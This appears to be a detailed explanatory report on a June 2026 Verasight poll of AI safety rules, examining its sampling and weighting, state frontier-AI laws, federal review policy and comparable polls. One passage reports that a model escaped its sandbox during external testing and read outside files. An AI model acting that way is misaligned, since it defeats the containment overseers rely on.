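# American support for AI safety disclosure and federal oversight in Verasight's June 2026 poll

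## The survey and how it was carried out

In June 2026 the American survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 US adults whether they supported three rules for artificial intelligence. It found that 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% supported requiring independent review of those systems before release, and 81% supported allowing the federal government to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. The full results are in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026).

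Safety tests here check whether a model can do serious harm or help someone else do it, for instance by attacking computer networks, helping to develop a weapon or escaping human control. The questionnaire did not define "most powerful AI systems". The closest term in law and in the industry is "frontier models", which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Academic researchers founded Verasight, and its clients include universities, news organizations and large companies. One co-founder, Peter Enns, is a professor of government at Cornell University and the firm's chief data scientist. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a data page on the AI survey's results, lists the firm itself as sponsor. No outside client paid for the survey, which removes one common worry about policy polls, that a company or campaign group bought the questions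 it wanted. A self-funded poll is still a form of advertising, and Verasight's first report on the results, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), ends with an invitation to prospective clients.

The questionnaire had 17 questions. It began with the AI tools people knew and used, then asked about their attitudes toward AI and how anxious and how excited they felt about it in various areas of life. Question eight covered all three rules and let respondents choose strong support, support, opposition or strong opposition, with no "not sure" option. Later questions covered particular dangers (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control), the motives of AI companies that propose regulation, who should judge whether a model is safe, personal finances, and whether AI companies and seven other industries do more good or harm. If the numbering follows the order in which people saw the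 questions, the lead-in to the question about the rules was fairly even, because respondents had just rated their anxiety in six areas and their excitement in six more, and had not yet seen the list of dangers.

### Dates and discrepancies

Verasight conducted the poll on June 18 and 19. The first report appeared on June 29 and the data page on July 13. Most press coverage came at about the same time as the data page, so many readers will have learned of the poll more than three weeks after the interviews. On a separate question, 69% of respondents supported moving half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and both The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* and TechRadar's *‘The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors’* led with that result.

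The survey began six days after the Trump administration ordered limits on two new models from the AI company Anthropic, which took them offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Verasight said the dispute prompted the survey. The government did not lift the limits until June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

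Verasight's pages differ on a few small details, including the field dates. The source line of the June 29 report gives them as "June 18 - 29". This is almost certainly a mistake, since the full results and the data page both give June 18–19 for the same 1,690 people, and the report was published on the 29th.

Support for the blocking power is 81% in the full results and the first report but 80% on the data page. Rounding probably explains the difference. The data page breaks its 80% into 45% strong support and 36% support, which add up to 81%, but the exact total could still round to 80%. The share who would leave the final say in safety disputes to AI companies also differs, at 15% in the full results and 16% on the data page. Adding rounded figures cannot explain this gap, because the share comes from a single answer. Someone may have rounded twice, or the two pages may have used slightly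 different weights. Neither gap is big enough to change the reading of any result, and this report uses 81% from here on.

### Recruitment

An online panel is a standing pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys. To build a probability-based panel, a firm draws people at random, often from a list of home addresses, and admits only those people. *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a set of rules from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, defines the method as selecting people from a known list on which each person has a known, non-zero chance of being chosen. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a survey of this kind, conducted the same summer with 1,320 US adults. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, such as people who clicked on an advertisement, and nobody knows what chance any given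 adult had of joining.

Verasight recruits its panel by writing to randomly drawn addresses, texting randomly chosen people, and targeting others online. *Better data starts with better recruitment* reports a panel of more than 200,000 Americans. Verasight emailed panel members invitations to the AI survey. Its method statement does not give the number of respondents from each recruitment source, which AAPOR asks for. Because people recruited through online targeting have no known chance of selection, the sample does not meet the definition of a probability sample, and Verasight describes its own panel as nonprobability. For most purposes it belongs with the opt-in panels, though many of those do no random recruitment.

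Researchers at organizations that sell competing kinds of samples disagree about how much this matters. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, argue that AI-driven fraud and changes in recruitment have made volunteer samples riskier than they used to be. Both work at NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago that sells probability samples. Enns and Marshall (2026), of Verasight, respond in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection loses most of its advantage when hardly anyone responds. They put response rates for the most rigorous probability surveys at about 1.6 to 3.4%, and think the few who respond are very unlikely to resemble the rest.

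Enns and Marshall's best evidence comes from elections. Among 355 surveys of likely voters from the last two months of the 2020 campaign, the probability samples missed by six points on average, more than the nonprobability samples did, and all 81 probability samples overstated Joe Biden's share of the vote. The 2024 record is less clear. Probability samples were 0.9 points more accurate overall, but about a point less accurate when the comparison included only firms that met certain transparency standards. Enns and Marshall also concede that nobody can assume a nonprobability sample represents the public on characteristics the survey did not measure, which bears directly on the AI survey. They add that the same is now true of probability samples.

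A more direct check is to ask a panel questions whose true figures are already known. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, from 2023, did this with three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples. Across 28 benchmarks, the average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Verasight was not among the firms tested, so Enns, Goranson and colleagues asked 4,047 Verasight panelists about 25 of the 28 benchmarks in September 2023. The errors were smaller than in any of Pew's opt-in samples, and the estimates were on average within about 1.5 points of those from the probability-based panels.

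That is a good result, but the firm evaluated its own work. The 2023 test also had more than twice as many respondents as the AI survey, ran for eight days instead of two, and used weights for smoking and type of home, which the AI survey did not. The benchmarks covered topics like home ownership and military service. There is no official count of opinions about AI, so nobody can check the 89% the same way.

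### Quality checks and weighting

People who take surveys only for the reward are a particular problem for opt-in polls. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, studied 11,114 respondents to an opt-in survey that Pew ran in November 2024. Before any screening, 7% of them answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, which almost nobody answering truthfully would do. In an earlier Pew study, the share was 8% in opt-in samples and between 1% and 2% in probability-based panels. Respondents who agree with everything would raise the measured support for any rule a poll describes.

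Verasight requires each panelist to reply to a text message on a mobile phone registered with a major US carrier, and internet-only numbers do not count. During a survey, the firm checks for automated responses, inattention, speeding, and straight-lining (choosing the same option all the way down a list). Afterward, it removes duplicates and people who finished far faster than the typical respondent. It pays panelists for every survey they are invited to, including those that screen them out, so that they gain nothing by lying about who they are.

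The familiar checks are probably the weaker ones. Mercer reports that tests for speeding and straight-lining miss most bogus respondents, as do many attention checks. Phone verification and limits on how many surveys a person may take seem more promising, though Mercer's study did not test them. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) found AI programs posing as people in 11 to 16% of responses from Amazon's MTurk marketplace, but in 1% or less on every other platform tested. Verasight (2026) cites two outside studies that found almost no sign of such programs in its data.

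Even if all the defenses failed and 7% of the sample were bogus respondents who supported whatever they were asked about, removing them would lower the 89% to about 88% and the 81% to about 80%. Bogus respondents could badly distort a finding about a small minority, but they cannot produce majorities of this size.

After the checks, Verasight weighted the responses to make the sample match the population, giving more weight to people from groups the sample had too few of and less to people from groups it had too many of. The targets for age, race and ethnicity, sex, income, education, region and metropolitan status came from the government's Current Population Survey for May 2026. Verasight also weighted on party identification, using a three-year average from Pew's reference surveys, and on the 2024 presidential vote. The data page omits these two political targets, but its list is probably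 just incomplete, since the full results and Verasight's general account of its method both include them.

Weighting on party and past vote makes it unlikely that a surplus of Democrats or Republicans explains the headline figures. It does not correct for traits that were not weighting targets, such as AI use. In this sample, 24% of people said they never used AI tools and 17% said they used them several times a day, but the survey did not weight those shares to match the population. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and politics, the weighted results will reflect that difference. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower support for regulation.

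### The margin of error

Verasight reports a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. Sampling error is the part of a survey's error that comes from interviewing some people instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives a certain answer, the margin at the customary 95% level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The formula gives the largest margin of error when p is one half, and pollsters usually quote that figure for a survey as a whole. With 1,690 respondents, it is 2.4 points.

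The reported figure is larger because of the weights. When some answers count for more than others, the estimate depends more heavily on fewer people and becomes less stable. The design effect measures this loss of precision. According to Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, a public calculator with notes on method, it can be estimated by dividing the sum of the squared weights by the square of their sum and multiplying by the number of respondents. If all the weights are equal, the design effect is exactly 1. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise.

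Verasight does not state its design effect, but it can be calculated from the two margins of error. The margin grows with the square root of the design effect, so dividing 2.8 by 2.38 (the unrounded margin for a simple random sample) and squaring the result gives a design effect of roughly 1.4. Weighting therefore reduced the effective sample to about 1,225 people, a little over a quarter below the actual sample size. The loss is larger in Langer Research's worked example, where a design effect of 1.5 reduces 1,000 interviews to an effective sample of 667.

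The 2.8-point margin of error applies to results near 50%, and the margin is smaller for results further from 50%. With 1,225 respondents, it is about 1.8 points for disclosure and independent review, both at 89%, and about 2.2 points for the blocking power, at 81%. The eight-point gap between the blocking power and the other two rules is therefore well beyond sampling error. It is also more reliable than a gap between two separate polls would be, because the same people rated all three rules, so anything unusual about the sample affected all three answers.

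This arithmetic treats the respondents as a random sample, which they were not. Langer Research says the calculation requires a probability-based sample. AAPOR lets nonprobability surveys publish a measure of precision only if they define it and explain the model behind it, including how they validated its assumptions. Verasight cites the design effect and the "classical random sampling formula" in its method statement but offers no such validation. The 1.8 points are therefore better read as the minimum uncertainty. A rougher but more realistic allowance is the average error of 5.8 points that Pew Research Center found in opt-in samples. If the poll overstated support by that much, actual support would still be about 83% for disclosure and independent review and 75% for the blocking power.

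## Publishing the results of safety tests

Verasight introduced the three rules with the question "To what extent do you support or oppose each of the following AI regulations?" The first rule would make AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their most powerful systems. According to Verasight's data page, 54.8% of respondents strongly supported the rule, 34.4% supported it, 7.9% opposed it and 2.9% strongly opposed it. Strong supporters outnumbered all opponents by about five to one.

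Respondents had to decide for themselves how much a company would publish, when, and about which tests. Someone who pictured a one-page summary and someone who pictured every test score could both answer "strongly support". Public debate about AI disclosure mixes together at least five duties:

- Publishing a safety plan means describing in advance how the company will test its models and what it will do if a test reveals a danger.
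- Publishing a summary of tests means telling the public, for each model, what the company tested and broadly what it found.
- Publishing full results means releasing enough detail about scores, methods and test material for outsiders to check the company's conclusions.
- Reporting incidents means notifying an authority after something has gone wrong.
- Reporting privately to government means giving officials risk assessments that the public does not see.

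Verasight's wording rules out safety plans, which contain no results, and reports that only officials can read, which are not public. It could still mean either a summary or the full results. The difference matters because companies already publish a good deal, California already requires summaries, and New York will require them from January 2027.

### What companies already publish

When a leading developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document about the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. The two names refer to one model with stricter and looser safeguards.

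Anthropic gives numerical scores for its tests on biological weapons. In two long tests of whether the model could plan how to acquire a dangerous virus, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for notable ability. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Another test asked it to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus but evade DNA manufacturers' screening. It met all the criteria for one virus out of ten. Anthropic also had experts rate how much the model helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, and one chemist gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

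Some of the card is unflattering. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that during external testing the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it.

Anthropic's published safety results have several kinds of omissions. The company does not release the genetic sequences behind two of its biology tests, because a model that had seen them in training would get a misleadingly high score. It describes the model's weaknesses as a researcher without quoting examples. It did not run an older set of automated tests of AI research skill, since recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. In the public version of its August risk report, it redacted many of its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its own research.

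This is far more than a summary but less than full results. The redacted measures matter most, because Anthropic relies partly on them to conclude that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself.

Published results can also be wrong. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and corrected some of the scores on September 22, after finding that it had set up a health test incorrectly. It had already removed a comparison chart as confusing and added more about the limits of its alignment tests. The card opens with a dated log of these changes. Without it, returning readers couldn't easily tell that a figure had changed.

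### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy documents, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million, and concern catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

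*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.law, requires a large developer to "clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website a frontier AI framework", which is a safety plan. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions.

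New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law and also requires developers to publish "summaries" of assessments and their results. It is stricter in places, requiring developers to describe their safety plans "in detail" and to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

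| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes, "in detail" |
| Publish a summary of tests and results | Yes, by the time of release | Yes, by the time of release |
| Publish full results | No | No |
| Report incidents | To the state within 15 days | To the state within 72 hours |
| Report privately to government | Summaries of risks from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | The same summaries, but the state must agree to any other schedule |

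Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and the public will get only anonymized annual overviews. Reportable incidents are mostly ones that cause death or injury, so Anthropic's sandbox incident, which the company rated low in severity, probably would not have qualified. New York also requires a "disclosure statement" from large developers, but it covers ownership and contact details, not test results.

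If a summary of results counts as disclosing them, both laws come close to providing what 89% of respondents supported. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes SB 53 as requiring developers to publish "the results" of their assessments, without mentioning summaries. Few survey respondents are likely to have distinguished between results and summaries if an advocacy group that specializes in AI policy did not.

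On a strict reading, neither law is enough, and the missing detail is only one reason. Both laws cover catastrophic risks, while "safety testing" could just as well mean tests of how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. Anthropic and OpenAI publish results on self-harm, but neither law requires them to. The duty to publish results also begins only when a model is released, and a company's most powerful system may well be one it uses only internally. Until release, the state receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and the public receives nothing about the model's test results. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these risk assessments public. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, later amendments removed them from the public disclosure requirements. A respondent who took "most powerful AI systems"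 literally was supporting something closer to the earlier version.

### Objections to a disclosure rule

Some test results would help an attacker. A company that tests whether its model can evade DNA screening may end up with designs that evade it, and one that tests hacking ability may end up with working attacks. Publishing either would be reckless, but a company can publish a score without them, as Anthropic did with its score of one virus out of ten. Both laws also allow redactions necessary to protect public safety, cybersecurity or national security. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

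Criminals can learn something even from a bare score. OpenAI's card states that GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, which would help anyone choosing a tool for a cyberattack. But attackers can learn much of this by trying a model once it is available, and the people who defend hospitals and power grids need the same warning. The case for publishing scores therefore seems strong for released models. The case for publishing the test material is weaker because secret questions make for better tests, as Anthropic's unpublished sequences show. The usual solution is to let a trusted outside evaluator see the questions.

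Companies also worry about trade secrets, since detailed results can reveal how a model works or how fast a company's research is moving. Both laws also allow redactions for this reason, but that answer is less convincing here because a company has an obvious motive to call an embarrassing result a trade secret. Neither law requires an official to approve a redaction before publication. The written justification and the stored original would help an investigator later, and both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Whether this is enough will depend on how often the states check what companies have redacted.

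A more basic problem is that a company can only publish the results of tests it has run. Both laws require a developer to summarize the assessments it carries out under a safety plan it writes itself, and neither law lists the tests a developer must run. A company that tests little therefore has little to report, while one that searches hard for dangers produces a more alarming report. Verasight's rule, as worded, has the same weakness, because a company that ran no safety tests could comply by publishing nothing.

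The laws partly address this by requiring a large developer to publish its plan and follow it. New York can fine a company that fails to do so up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company therefore cannot lawfully promise a test and then skip it. It can rewrite the plan, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public can then see when a company weakens its plan, but the laws don't stop it from doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that "mere transparency is insufficient", and Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited". In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledge that safety will depend partly on the care developers take.

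Other critics think a law is unnecessary. Utah's HB 286, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required large developers to publish safety and child protection plans and summaries of risk assessments. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, told Deseret News (2026) that AI companies had already shown they could respond quickly to market forces. Kirk Cullimore, the state senate majority leader, worried that the bill would influence how companies build future models, whereas Utah had preferred to regulate how people use existing ones. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, replied that competition had made safety an afterthought, so companies needed a legal reason to follow their own rules.

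The system cards support both sides to some extent. They show that leading companies will publish a lot, including bad news, but also that each company decides what to include. California's legislators justified SB 53 partly by finding that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. A mandatory summary would change little at a company that already publishes 200 pages, but it would matter more at a company that publishes less, or whenever any company would prefer not to disclose its results.

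### Other polls on disclosure

Two state polls from 2026 asked about related rules, though neither published question matches Verasight's. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026), paid for by Anthropic, reached Massachusetts voters by phone, text message and online shortly after Verasight's interviews. In Utah, Public Opinion Strategies asked about HB 286 in January. Two advocacy groups that supported the bill, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, commissioned that poll, and both had also sponsored SB 53 in California. The Utah figure in the table comes from a press release for the bill, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* (2026).

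| Poll and sponsor | Sample | Rule | Support | Oppose | Don't know or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, self-funded | 1,690 US adults | Publicly disclose safety-test results | 89% | 11% | Not offered |
| MassINC Polling Group, for Anthropic | 1,264 Massachusetts registered voters | "Publicly explain how they handle major risks" | 86% | 8% | 7% |
| Same poll | Same | "Publicly explain any major change they make to their safety plan" | 85% | 8% | 7% |
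| Same poll | Same | Package: assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans, report incidents, face penalties | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| Public Opinion Strategies, for Secure AI Project and Encode AI | Utah voters | Implement safety protocols to manage critical risks and protect children | 90% | Not given | Not given |

The Massachusetts poll is mainly evidence about safety plans, because none of its questions covered test results. Support was still very similar. Excluding the 7% who gave no opinion, about 91% wanted companies to explain publicly how they handle major risks, slightly more than the 89% in Verasight's poll, where everyone had to choose a side.

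Strong support was higher in Massachusetts, at 66% compared with 55% in Verasight's survey. The answer options may explain part of the gap. The milder positive answer was "somewhat support" in Massachusetts but "support" in Verasight's survey, and a person who firmly backs a rule might be content to choose "support". The Massachusetts respondents had also just answered a question about AI enabling chemical, biological and nuclear harm, whereas Verasight listed dangers after asking about the rules. Massachusetts also leans Democratic, so its results can't be applied directly to the whole country.

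The same poll found that 85% supported requiring companies to check regularly whether their systems could cause very serious harm, about the same share as supported the public explanations. So, at least in Massachusetts, voters who want openness appear to want testing as well. But only 13% had heard a great deal or a fair amount about state lawmakers' efforts to write safety rules for powerful AI, so most were probably reacting to the proposals as the pollster described them.

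Support for the full package was lower, at 75%. That question combined several duties with penalties, and more people gave no opinion. When the pollster told the same voters that New York and California had adopted rules on safety plans and incident reports, 79% supported similar requirements in Massachusetts. GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, reported that support for nine individual rules averaged 56%. That cannot be right, because even the least popular rule, fines of up to $1 million per violation, had 77% support.

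The Utah result is harder to interpret. Deseret News reported that more than 90% of voters supported every component of HB 286. That would include the publishing duties if the pollsters asked about them separately, but the article didn't give the questions or the number of people interviewed. The only item the press release describes is about implementing safety protocols, not publishing anything, and it mentions protecting children, which few people would oppose. The poll suggests that rules of this kind can be popular in a Republican state, but it provides little evidence about support for publishing test results in particular.

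The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) draws on a much larger December 2025 survey of 6,200 voters nationwide, including more than 500 in Utah. It predicts that HB 286 will be popular, but its published Utah results include no question about publishing safety plans or test results. They cover states' right to regulate AI and fines for companies whose systems cause harm. For direct evidence on the bill, the institute cites the Public Opinion Strategies poll. In Utah, 63% of Republican voters and 68% of Democratic voters supported states' right to regulate AI, well below the 90% of all voters who supported safety protocols in the Public Opinion Strategies poll.

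## Independent review before release

The survey next asked about making AI companies submit their most powerful systems to "independent, third-party evaluators" before releasing them. A disclosure rule, by contrast, lets a company test its own models as long as it publishes the results. The lead-in question and answer options were the same as for disclosure. In total, 89% of respondents supported the rule (53% strongly and 36% less strongly), and 12% opposed it. The figures add up to more than 100% because of rounding.

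The answers are almost identical to those on disclosure, where strong support was 55% and ordinary support 34%. Yet an outside review would burden a company much more, because it would have to hand over an unreleased model and wait for a verdict that may be unwelcome, whereas publishing results takes little time once the tests are done. If most respondents had weighed these burdens, the figures would probably differ more. It seems more likely that many people wanted somebody to check powerful AI systems and cared little about how each rule would work.

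### How a review works

In a review before release, evaluators get access to the model, test it and report their findings, and then somebody decides how to respond.

Giving reviewers access to an unreleased model is delicate because the model is a valuable secret. In August 2026, the Trump administration drew up a framework for government reviews that provides for storing models in high-security environments and keeping detailed logs of who opens them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release. Submitting a late version lets evaluators test what the public will get, but it leaves the company less time to fix any problems they find.

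Lawmakers can also make it easier for outside evaluators to get access to models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's draft of the state's new AI law, giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can do this without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

Evaluators then try to find out what the model can do, for instance by asking it to break into a test network or plan how to produce a weapon. They can easily miss a danger they were not looking for. The federal benchmarks that President Trump ordered in June measure cyber capabilities, so evaluators who relied on them alone could overlook a model that was unusually good at biology. Verasight did not name any kind of harm in its question or say who would choose the tests.

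An independent reviewer's report may go to the public, to a government or only to the company, so independent review doesn't guarantee disclosure. The federal government's AI testing center stopped publishing its safety reports this year, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Verasight's poll did not specify what would happen after a bad report. Such a report could require the company to fix the model and resubmit it, give a regulator grounds to stop the release, or only embarrass the company. Companies sometimes hold models back on their own. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28 over safety concerns, as NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes.

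Since 89% of respondents supported review and 81% supported a federal power to block risky systems, at least 70% must have supported both (89 + 81 − 100). At least 8% supported review but opposed the blocking power, so they presumably wanted a bad report to lead to something milder. Verasight has not published the actual overlap.

### Who reviews what

Pollsters and journalists use "review", "testing" and "audit" loosely for at least four arrangements.

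Verasight's phrase "independent, third-party evaluators" most naturally refers to private evaluation, in which an outside company or research group tests a particular model. No state or federal law described here requires such testing before a release. A developer can comply with the California and New York transparency laws by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

In government testing, public employees fill that role. A government agency is also a third party in the sense that it did not build the model, so some of the 89% may have been thinking of federal officials. The main civilian testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

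An audit of procedures checks whether a company followed its safety plan. The auditor might read test records and interview staff without testing a model. Under voluntary early access, the company chooses whether to let testers use a model before release. The testers may be officials or private specialists.

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, combines government testing with voluntary early access. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. By its own terms, the order does not authorize any mandatory licensing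 or preclearance.

Trump signed the order 16 days before Verasight's interviews began, so voluntary government review was already official policy when respondents answered. Such reviews also took place that summer. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the July 9 release of GPT-5.6, and that Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

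The administration finalized the order's framework in August but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework covers only closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and excludes open models, which anyone can download. Axios reported that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capability or a national security risk.

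Illinois chose mandatory audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, about two and a half weeks after the poll. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit rules in detail. From January 1, 2028, any large frontier developer, defined as in California, must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is complying with the law's requirements for its safety plan. The auditor's report must cover:

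- whether the developer substantially complied or materially deviated
- its internal controls and governance
- the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who can seek penalties as high as New York's if a developer breaks its own plan. The audit rules do not require the auditor's approval before a release.

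On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that also mentions outside auditors. News reports differ on what the auditors would examine. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which sounds like testing models. NPR reports that they would assess whether a company's internal controls work, which sounds like an audit of procedures. Trump called the accord "morally binding". By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

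| Policy | Mandatory? | Before each release? | What does the reviewer examine? | Who is the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in Verasight's question | Yes | Yes | The AI system | Independent third party |
| June 2 executive order | No | Yes, for covered models that companies submit | The model | Federal officials |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | No, once a year | Compliance with safety-plan requirements | Independent auditor |
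| September 29 accord | No | Not specified in news reports | Systems or internal controls, depending on the report | Independent external auditor |

The rule that 89% supported therefore goes further than any of these policies. The federal order covers review before release but lets companies decline, while Illinois requires audits but doesn't tie them to a release. Illinois could still influence a future federal law. A developer can satisfy parts of Illinois's SB 315 by following an equivalent federal regime, but Morrison Foerster points out that the regime must include independent audits to qualify. California and New York have no such condition.

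### Two polls from May 2026

Two organizations that wanted more oversight polled on government testing and independent review in early May, while the White House was still deciding what its order would contain.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which has argued that California's SB 53 would be too weak as a national standard, had Morning Consult interview 750 Republican voters on May 8–10. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the full question wording and a margin of error of 4 points. The Institute for Family Studies, a marriage and family think tank, polled 1,000 Americans with YouGov on May 7. In *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, the institute supports government vetting of AI, opposes blocking state AI laws and urges reviews that also cover harm to children and families.

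| Poll | Proposal | Support | Oppose | Neutral or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, US adults | Required third-party review before deployment | 89% | 12% | Not offered |
| ARI, Republican voters | Required third-party audits | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| ARI, Republican voters | Government testing plan that Trump was considering | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| Institute for Family Studies, voters | White House plan to vet AI systems for safety | 82% | 4% | 14% |

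ARI's most useful question asked people to choose between policies, so it isn't in the table. 71% thought the law should require independent security testing for the most advanced systems, 17% preferred companies to test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards at all. There was no "not sure" option. This result is stronger evidence than a simple support figure because most respondents chose the requirement over a milder policy.

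The poll question paired mandatory testing with independent testers and voluntary testing with companies testing themselves. Respondents could not choose voluntary testing by outsiders, which is roughly what Trump adopted in June. Some of the 71% may therefore have cared more about who did the testing than about whether the law required it.

The 85% for audits is less informative. ARI asked about "independent third-party audits" to verify that companies' systems were secure and posed no major national security risks, so the question combined an audit of a company with a judgment about its models. Earlier questions had also exposed respondents to a good deal of one side's case. The first question concerned terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, and two questions before the audit item, 82% agreed that "Big Tech companies" building powerful AI should not police themselves. In another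 item, 71% sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to keep things safe, and 12% with former White House AI adviser David Sacks's call to let the private sector "cook". ARI asked separately about delaying or approving releases, which concerns the power to block a system.

The Institute for Family Studies article does not include the question wording. It describes the White House as considering mandatory testing and quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, comparing the process to the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval. Anyone who had that comparison in mind was supporting something much stronger than the order Trump signed less than a month later. The article reports results for "voters" without saying how many of the 1,000 people were voters.

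In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 90% of Trump voters supported White House vetting and 3% opposed it. Support from Harris voters was also high, at 79%, even though the plan came from Trump's White House. In ARI's poll, taken within three days of the first, 76% of Republican voters supported Trump's plan to test systems for national security risks and 12% opposed it. Trump voters and Republican voters are not identical groups, but they overlap heavily, so the 14-point gap in support is probably due partly to differences in the questions or the samples.

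The same poll suggests that people want reviews to cover more than the federal government does. Voters supported evaluating AI for its effects on children and families (87%) about as much as for national security (88%). The institute then listed 11 kinds of harm, and strong majorities supported evaluating each one. This is weak evidence about priorities, since people who approve of whatever a pollster lists would give the same answers. It does show that the public doesn't confine "safety" to cyberattacks, the concern behind the June order.

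### Delay, capacity and independence

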